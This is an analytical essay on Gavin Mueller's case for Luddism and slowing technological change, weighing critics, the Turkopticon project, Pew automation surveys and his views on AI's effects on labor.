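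Baker objects in Real Life that people with no machine to break, such as someone who holds three fast-food jobs or lives on disability insurance, may have little use for sabotage. He thinks the liveliest recent American struggles have been over housing, health insurance and policing. He sees these struggles as compatible with Luddism, because people who depend less on their jobs can take more risks at work. Martin makes the related point that Mueller leaves out the movement against nuclear power, which has had great success with hardly any sabotage and few of the industry's own workers taking part.

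That omission matters because Mueller also aims to turn critics of technology into Marxists. Martin asks what Marxism would add to an understanding of the anti-nuclear campaign. Mueller's general answer, which he gave to On the Media, is that the problems of technology come from the economic system that develops it. That answer is hard to apply to nuclear power, because the Soviet Union also built reactors and made it extremely difficult to protest against them.

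### Did he choose the cases to fit?

Mueller says in the book that he wants to show that "workers themselves have repeatedly become Luddites in struggle", not simply to tell movements to break machines. A collection of examples is enough to prove that, but it can't show how often technology harms workers, because a historian who looks for resistance will find it and may miss people who welcomed a new machine. Because the second premise says "often", it needs a wider sample than Mueller provides.

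Baker also finds that Mueller's heroes liked technology more than the label suggests. William Morris favored machinery that would shorten working hours, and Walter Benjamin admired film. The IWW leader Bill Haywood said "the less work the better", which could be a post-work slogan. The Black Panthers, who warned that automation was shutting Black Americans out of work, called for "people's community control of modern technology". Baker takes some of this evidence from Mueller's own book, so Mueller can't have been hiding it. But it means that several of the people he cites wanted to take over the machines and use them better, as his opponents do.

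Marx is the most important of these writers whose work supports both sides. Orthodox Marxists held that capitalism develops the "forces of production", by which they usually meant machinery, until private ownership starts to hold them back and a revolution sets them free. Mueller argues that Marx also counted human skill and its conscious use among these forces. On that reading, a machine that makes a weaver's skill useless destroys part of what socialism was supposed to set free. Mueller can also cite *Capital*, where Marx says that one could write a history of inventions made solely as weapons against working-class revolt. But Marx was also pleased that workers eventually learned to attack the way capitalists used machinery rather than the machinery itself. Mueller's reading of Marx is possible, and his conclusion does not depend on Marx's agreement.

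Current Affairs raises a more practical concern, that the word "Luddite" has a bad reputation. It answers that "socialist" was an insult in American politics until Bernie Sanders embraced it, but concedes that Sanders lost. Mueller has made the task harder by asking Marxists to accept the name "Luddite" and critics of technology to accept the name "Marxist", which is also unpopular.

### What counts as Luddism

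In the same 2020 essay, Mueller lists five features of Luddism. Its first value is autonomy, including workers' freedom to set their own standards. It looks closely at how a technology affects the labor process, and it doubts that efficiency is a good goal in itself. It can also spread through collective action. Finally, it is antagonistic, because it opposes capitalist social relations and does not expect state reforms or an abundance of goods to end them.

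These features separate Luddism from technophobia, since a weaver can want a loom that she controls. Mueller calls back-to-nature primitivism a dead end. He is equally opposed to treating personal abstention, such as staying off social media at weekends, as a solution, because one person's habits put no pressure on an employer. He also rejects what he calls romantic humanism, the complaint that technology cuts people off from what makes them human. For him, "the problem of technology is its role in capitalism".

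Loeb compares this with a neo-Luddite manifesto that Chellis Glendinning published in 1990. She too said that neo-Luddites were not against technology, but she listed whole classes of it to dismantle, including computers. Mueller has no such list, and Loeb asks whether he thinks any technologies are beyond saving. When On the Media asked how to recognize a good technology, Mueller recommended talking to the people who work with it. He imagined weavers who had kept control of their trade and adopted new machines on their own terms, and said his jeans might last longer as a result. The advice is sensible, but workers may disagree with each other or with their customers. Muldoon also finds no clear way to tell harmful uses from beneficial ones in *Fully Decelerated Carbon-Neutral Luddism* (2021).

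The examples Mueller accepts are very mixed. He told the same program about shoppers who stole from self-checkout machines and swapped tips on Reddit. They reasoned that the store had made them do a cashier's job for nothing and owed them a discount. He also praised American farmers who installed pirated software because John Deere had locked them out of repairing their own tractors. The company charged $230, plus $130 an hour, for a technician to plug in a connector. The farmers' complaint was fair, but many farmers are small producers, whose politics Mueller criticized in 2018, and the farmers he praised were trying to keep the machine running.

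If Luddism requires all five features, the shoppers, the farmers and the silk worker who wanted his half-day probably don't qualify. If one or two are enough, almost any friction with a boss or a company counts. The third premise is then true nearly by definition, and a Marxist could become a Luddite without changing any of her views. Mueller leans toward the loose reading. He calls Luddism "a kind of diffuse sensibility" and wants no litmus tests for who belongs. Marxist Left Review says that calling it a political current is "over-egging it", which seems right on the loose reading.

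### Turkopticon

Mueller cited Turkopticon to Computer Weekly as technology that can protect workers' autonomy and help them organize. It is a good test of that claim because one of its founders has documented what happened over fifteen years. Turkopticon serves people who work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where companies and researchers post small jobs such as transcribing audio or labeling data for machine learning. Amazon classes the workers as independent contractors, so they have no right to a minimum wage. Irani (2025), in *Turkopticon*, recounts how she and Six Silberman built a browser extension in 2009 that let workers review employers and read other workers' warnings before accepting a job.

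For its first ten years, it matched only part of his definition. The reviews dealt directly with working conditions and gave workers a little more autonomy by helping them avoid bad employers. Workers didn't particularly use them to question efficiency. On the site's forums, workers were already sharing scripts that automated parts of their jobs, which suggests that they liked automation when they controlled it. Their antagonism was mostly toward individual employers and did not extend to Amazon's rules.

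The reviews spread, and 20,000 workers a month used Turkopticon at its peak. But Irani writes that a decade of this mutual aid had not led to organized struggle against the system that caused the complaints. Amazon didn't fix those causes and in effect left Turkopticon's volunteers to look after its workers for free, and many of them burned out. On some forums, people were afraid even to discuss organizing because arguments over it could turn so bitter. Irani had hoped the reviews would lead to solidarity, so her report that they didn't is especially credible.

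In 2019 she raised money and formed a committee of Mechanical Turk workers, who turned the project into an advocacy organization. Only they could vote on key decisions, and they began campaigning for changes at Amazon. This later Turkopticon fits Mueller's definition much better, especially in its antagonism and collective action. It also supports a modest version of his fourth premise, in which shared resistance gives workers something to organize around. Thousands of workers had been warning each other about bad employers for ten years, but turning that into a campaign still took money, a committee and weekly meetings.

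## Slowing technological change, and what Mueller says about AI

Mueller thinks employers keep depriving workers of the time they need to organize. In *Decelerate Now*, a December 2020 essay he adapted from his book for *Logic* magazine, he calls for "decelerationist politics", which means slowing technological change while workers build up their organizations.

Mueller argues that constant reorganization leaves workers hardly any time to recover, "let alone fight". Suppose the pickers in a warehouse spend a year learning whom they can trust and which supervisors back down. The company then installs new scheduling software that scatters them across different shifts, and they have to start again. Mueller uses Walter Benjamin's image of the emergency brake to describe preventing this kind of disruption. He distinguishes it from the "slow lifestyle" of better-off people, and he makes no claim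 about what pace of life suits human nature.

But new technology has sometimes helped workers organize. The assembly line took skill away from car workers, but it also made a company's plants depend on one another. In the winter of 1936–37, strikers occupied a few General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, stopped much of the company's production and won union recognition in about six weeks. Mueller's argument is stronger where new technology scatters workers, as delivery apps do, than where it brings them together.

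Mueller's other reason for slowing technological change is that growth at companies such as Amazon and Walmart enriches their owners, who can spend the money on conservative causes and weaken workers further. This is a reasonable reply to people who want to let these companies grow and take them over later. But it applies to all growing fortunes, including those from land or oil, so it is more about wealth than technology.

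### Possible allies

Mueller hopes decelerationism can connect several existing movements. He considers tech workers among the most promising, because some in Silicon Valley had organized against harmful products and for the rights of blue-collar colleagues. He also names degrowth, which rejects the goal of endless economic growth; the right-to-repair movement, which wants people to be able to fix their own laptops and tractors; and the Maintainers, a research network that studies the upkeep of existing technology instead of innovation.

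Mueller admits that these projects are in some sense "incommensurate with one another". A degrowth campaigner, for example, might want a factory to make fewer cars, while its workers want to keep their jobs. They could agree on shorter hours at the same pay, but Mueller doesn't explain how such an agreement would be negotiated.

He also lists government measures that slow automation or its effects. Jeremy Corbyn proposed a robot tax in Britain, South Korea reduced its tax incentives for robotics, and France banned free shipping on discounted books to protect bookshops from Amazon. Mueller expected such reforms to be important to deceleration, although he doubted that they could end capitalism. By August 2023 he was stressing their limits. HOLO's *What Tech Workers Can Learn from Luddite Histories* (2023) quotes his review of *Blood in the Machine*, Brian Merchant's book on the Luddites, in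 which he wrote that escaping the future planned by Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk could take more than legislation and "might require a few hammers".

### Do most people want to slow down?

Mueller wrote in 2020 that people were "practically unanimous" in wanting to slow technological change. He cited a poll in which, he said, 85 percent of Americans favored restricting automation to "only the most dangerous forms of work". The 85 percent figure is correct, but he overstated what respondents had agreed to.

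The figure comes from Pew Research Center's *Automation in Everyday Life* (2017), a survey of 4,135 American adults in May 2017. Pew asked people to imagine that machines could do most of the jobs humans do, then asked whether they would favor it if machines "were mostly limited to doing jobs that are dangerous or unhealthy". Forty-seven percent strongly favored this and 38 percent favored it. The question was about an imagined future, and the limit was looser than the one Mueller described, so someone could support it without objecting to a new cash register today.

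Another question in the survey is better evidence for Mueller because it forced a choice. Fifty-eight percent said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can give to machines, even when the machines are better and cheaper, while 41 percent said businesses would be justified in replacing people. A majority therefore favored some form of deceleration, but support varied greatly with education. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans would favor policies to limit job and wage losses caused by automation* reports that seven in ten people with a high school diploma or less supported limits, compared with 41 percent of college graduates.

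When Pew asked workers about technology they had actually used, the answers were much less Luddite. Fifty-three percent said it had made their work more interesting, and 12 percent said less interesting. Even software that manages a person's daily schedule had helped 54 percent and harmed 9 percent. But 39 percent said technology had made their work more demanding, while 29 percent said less demanding. Pew put these questions only to people with jobs, which leaves out anyone a machine had put out of work for good. The answers are still a useful check on Mueller's history, which he built from cases of conflict.

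The survey supports Mueller's post-work opponents no better than it supports him. About six in ten people favored a guaranteed income if machines took most jobs, but half thought society places too little importance on working, and only 19 percent thought it places too much.

Skepticism about technology has become more fashionable since then. According to Northeastern University, the Wall Street Journal declared 2026 "Hot Luddite Summer", and doubts about AI are growing among young people.

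### The dispute with accelerationists and post-work writers

If a warehouse were about to automate, an accelerationist or a post-work socialist would welcome the new machines and fight over who owns them or who gets the proceeds. Mueller would try to keep the machines out until the workers were strong enough to bargain over them. He thinks a "socialist Amazon" would be a contradiction in terms because Amazon's innovations are inseparable from the way it exploits workers.

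Baker, who is sympathetic to Mueller, makes a good case for the other side in *Real Life*. He points out that companies such as Amazon coordinate production and delivery internally on an enormous scale, which undermines the claim that only markets can do this efficiently. He also doubts that people could win much more free time without keeping a lot of the technology capitalism has produced. But he notes that American socialists have tended to get excited about machines when the labor movement was losing. Clubs inspired by Edward Bellamy's novel spread after the repression that followed the Haymarket riot of 1886, and the Technocracy movement grew after the government crushed unions following the First World War. Both faded when mass movements returned. Two cases don't prove a pattern, but they suggest why people who have just been defeated are drawn to the idea that capitalism is already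 creating the conditions for socialism.

Verso published two replies to Mueller's book in April 2021. In the first, the political scientist James Muldoon complains that Mueller caricatures his opponents by making Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, which Muldoon considers only half serious, represent large parts of the left. Muldoon also defends Karl Kautsky, the leading Marxist theorist of the decades before the First World War, who Mueller says believed machines were neutral. Kautsky wanted workers to have considerable self-government, and warned that a communist economy without workplace democracy could become "a basis for despotism".

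Kautsky also saw a problem that Mueller's emphasis on autonomy leaves unresolved. If workers completely controlled a powerful industry, they could cut output and raise prices without considering anyone else. Power station workers, for example, could give themselves an excellent working life at the expense of everyone who needs heating. Kautsky therefore wanted some public body to balance the workers' interests with those of the community.

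Muldoon's best evidence of unfairness is *Inventing the Future*, the post-work book by Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams. They don't think technology is neutral either. They reject Taylor's system because its purpose was to exploit workers, but they describe most technology as "political but flexible", since people keep finding uses that its designers never planned. A public health service could use a warehouse's stock system to distribute medicine, for example, but it is hard to think of a liberating use for a wristband that times each picker. Mueller disagrees with Srnicek and Williams mainly about how much technology resembles the wristband. His praise for free software and Turkopticon puts him closer to them than his call for Marxists to become Luddites implies.

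The second reply, *How Value Weaponises the Machine* by the labor researcher Matt Cole (2021), mostly supports Mueller and adds an economic explanation. Cole starts from Marx's view that profit comes from workers, since machines only pass their own value on to the product. Employers therefore use machines to get more out of each minute of work. A machine also loses value when someone builds a better or cheaper one, even if it has barely worn out. A company that pays $100,000 for a system may see a competitor buy an equivalent one for $50,000 two years later. Marx thought this gave owners a reason to run new machines as long and hard as possible while they still had an advantage.

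The point about competition holds even without Marx's theory of value, and it poses a serious problem for decelerationism. If workers at one company block a cheaper method, their employer may lose business to a competitor that uses it. Slowing down would then require an industry-wide agreement or a law, so the reforms on Mueller's list matter more than his talk of hammers suggests.

Cole also argues that digital companies profit from the data workers produce as well as from the work itself. An Uber driver's phone and car produce data during each ride, which the company can use to improve its software. The weavers' craft was replaced by a machine, but in Cole's account workers now supply the material for building the machine simply by doing their jobs. He doesn't estimate what this data is worth, so it is hard to say how much it adds to ordinary exploitation. Mueller didn't answer either critic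 in the roundtable, whose third part was an extract about the Wobblies from his book.

### Is technology changing too fast or too slowly?

Muldoon read Mueller's book alongside two others that criticize optimism about automation, *Smart Machines and Service Work* by Jason E. Smith and *Automation and the Future of Work* by Aaron Benanav. Nafis Hasan reviewed all three in *Rage Against the Machines* for Science for the People. Benanav and Smith both argue that machines are not the reason good jobs are scarce.

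Benanav argues from productivity. If machines were replacing people quickly, output per worker should be rising fast, but in his data from 1950 to 2017, its growth was slowing. He blames excess manufacturing capacity worldwide and output that grows too slowly to create enough jobs. Smith blames technology companies for using their profits to buy back shares instead of investing, and adds that cheap labor removes the incentive to automate. When companies do automate, they often replace tasks instead of whole jobs. After cash machines were introduced, for instance, bank tellers sold loans and credit cards, while customers did part of the tellers' old work without pay.

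This research supports Mueller's argument against the post-work writers. Benanav thinks campaigners for a basic income have the order wrong, because only a well-organized working class could win a payment large enough to live on. Mueller also thinks workers have to organize first.

But it makes decelerationism harder to defend. Mueller complains of constant technological churn, while Benanav and Smith describe an economy with too little growth or investment. Both can be true, since an employer can change everyone's job with tracking software and barely increase output. But if slow growth is why too many people compete for too few jobs, slowing growth further could weaken workers even more. Degrowth would make this problem worse unless shorter hours spread the remaining work among more people. Benanav and Smith published their books in 2020, before today's AI systems, so their evidence can't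 show whether automation is still as weak as they found it.

### Who gets the time that software saves?

Mueller made his most detailed comments on AI in the October 2023 interview with Computer Weekly. He called the idea that AI will inevitably free people from drudgery a "dramatic oversimplification". In his view, machines restructure work and often make it worse for the people doing it. He thought AI might lead to "a worse version of what we have now" for those who work for a living, rather than to utopia or dystopia.

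An invented example shows why he thinks labor politics decides the outcome. Ten people at an insurance company each work 40 hours a week and earn $1,000. Each claim takes an hour, so together they settle 400 claims at a labor cost of $25 each. New software then cuts the time per claim to half an hour. The company could do any of these things:

| Company's choice | Staff | Hours each | Claims per week | Labor cost per claim |
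|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the hours, keep the weekly pay | 10 | 20 | 400 | $25.00 |
| Halve the staff | 5 | 40 | 400 | $12.50 |
| Double the quota | 10 | 40 | 800 | $12.50 |

The software is the same in each case. But if the company halves the hours, it saves nothing and still has to pay for the software, so it has little reason to do this unless the staff can force it to. If it pays by the hour, the staff would also have to fight to keep their weekly income. And the software weakens their position just when they need to bargain, because the company now knows it can manage with five people. This is the best argument for deceleration, since a team that organizes before the software arrives can still threaten to stop all the work.

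Mueller told Computer Weekly that automation in recent decades had generally left people working longer and harder. That is too sweeping, because average working hours have fallen in many rich countries since the 1970s. But some of the reductions support his larger point. German metalworkers won a 35-hour week after a long campaign that included a major strike in 1984, while American workers had similar machines and no comparable agreement.

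He saw the same conflict on a smaller scale in remote work. Many people found they could finish their jobs in less time at home than at the office, and they kept the spare time for themselves. Employers responded with software that records keystrokes, mouse movements and the time spent on websites or drafting emails. Managers and suppliers often justify it as a way to prevent burnout, but Mueller warned that they can easily adapt it for more intrusive monitoring. In the insurance example, it would let the company see who had finished early and could take more claims.

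### Hidden labor and inevitability

Mueller also said that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, depend on people who check and moderate huge amounts of data. He said somebody has to look at horrible material for eight hours a day until the trauma forces them to stop. He compared this with next-day delivery, which seems effortless to the customer because warehouse workers keep speeding up and drivers have no time for a toilet break. The comparison is a fair answer to anyone who thinks AI runs by itself, but it doesn't show that AI creates as much work as it removes, since a few thousand moderators could support a system that does the work of many more people.

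Mueller called the belief that technology follows its own path "an ideology", and said it benefits the people who own the companies and make the decisions. Merchant made a related point in a 2026 conversation with Jon Bateman for the Carnegie Endowment, saying that people should decide what they want machines to do whether or not AI can do it. Mueller is right that executives choose to build and install these systems, but a belief can be useful to owners and still be partly true. Each company may adopt AI because it expects its competitors to, which can make adoption very hard to stop even though people made every decision. Changing that would take collective action, which Mueller wants, but he gives little idea of how it could reach across companies and countries.

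Other socialists would rather use AI than slow it down. In Confronting Capitalism's *Is AI Coming for Our Jobs?*, Vivek Chibber and Melissa Naschek discuss why socialists should want to use AI for human flourishing. Mueller could accept that aim, as he accepted the aim of shorter hours, and still object to waiting for technology to bring it about.

He has continued to speak about the subject. His University of Amsterdam profile lists "AI and the Writer", a talk for the Writers' Guild of Great Britain in August 2023. In 2025 he gave "AI and the Automation of Everything" in Athens, "Contesting AI" in Birmingham and "Luddite Futures" at several places, including Columbia University. That year he published the article "The Uber Ideology" in *Dialogues in Human Geography* and wrote a preface for the second edition of the Greek translation of his book.

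In October 2025 Mueller was the guest on *Artificial Intelligence and Marx's View of Automation*, an episode of the Marxist-Humanist Initiative's podcast *Radio Free Humanity*. According to the episode description, he and the hosts discussed the money going into language models, the gap between the hype about them and what they can do, and how workers can fight their spread at work. The podcast's episode list includes an earlier appearance in April 2025 but none in 2026, and his university profile has no entries for 2026. The 2023 interview is still the best source for his opinions, because episode titles and descriptions are poor evidence of what a guest thinks.

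Mueller doesn't discuss catastrophic risks, such as humans losing control of AI, in that interview or in *Decelerate Now*. His remark about dystopia was about working life, and he wants to slow technology down so that workers can organize, which is a different aim from making AI safe.

### Replacement and restructuring

Mueller denied in 2023 that machines would free people from work, but this is compatible with people losing their jobs to machines. An employer can replace some workers and restructure the jobs of others in the same workplace. Suppose a call center with 100 staff installs a chatbot that answers the simple questions, and then lays off 30 people. The other 70 now deal only with complicated or angry callers, and the company may expect them to take as many calls as before.

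Employment figures would show the 30 lost jobs but not what happened to the other 70 workers, and his claim about restructuring is mostly about people like them. A researcher testing it would need to track their quotas, monitoring and pay as well as the number of jobs.

The balance between the two will depend on how much AI can do without help. If employers can hand whole jobs over to it, they may need only a few people to check the results. That would be a bigger problem for Mueller's politics than for his 2023 prediction, because slowdowns, strikes and sabotage put pressure on an employer by withdrawing work, and they lose their force when software can do the work instead.
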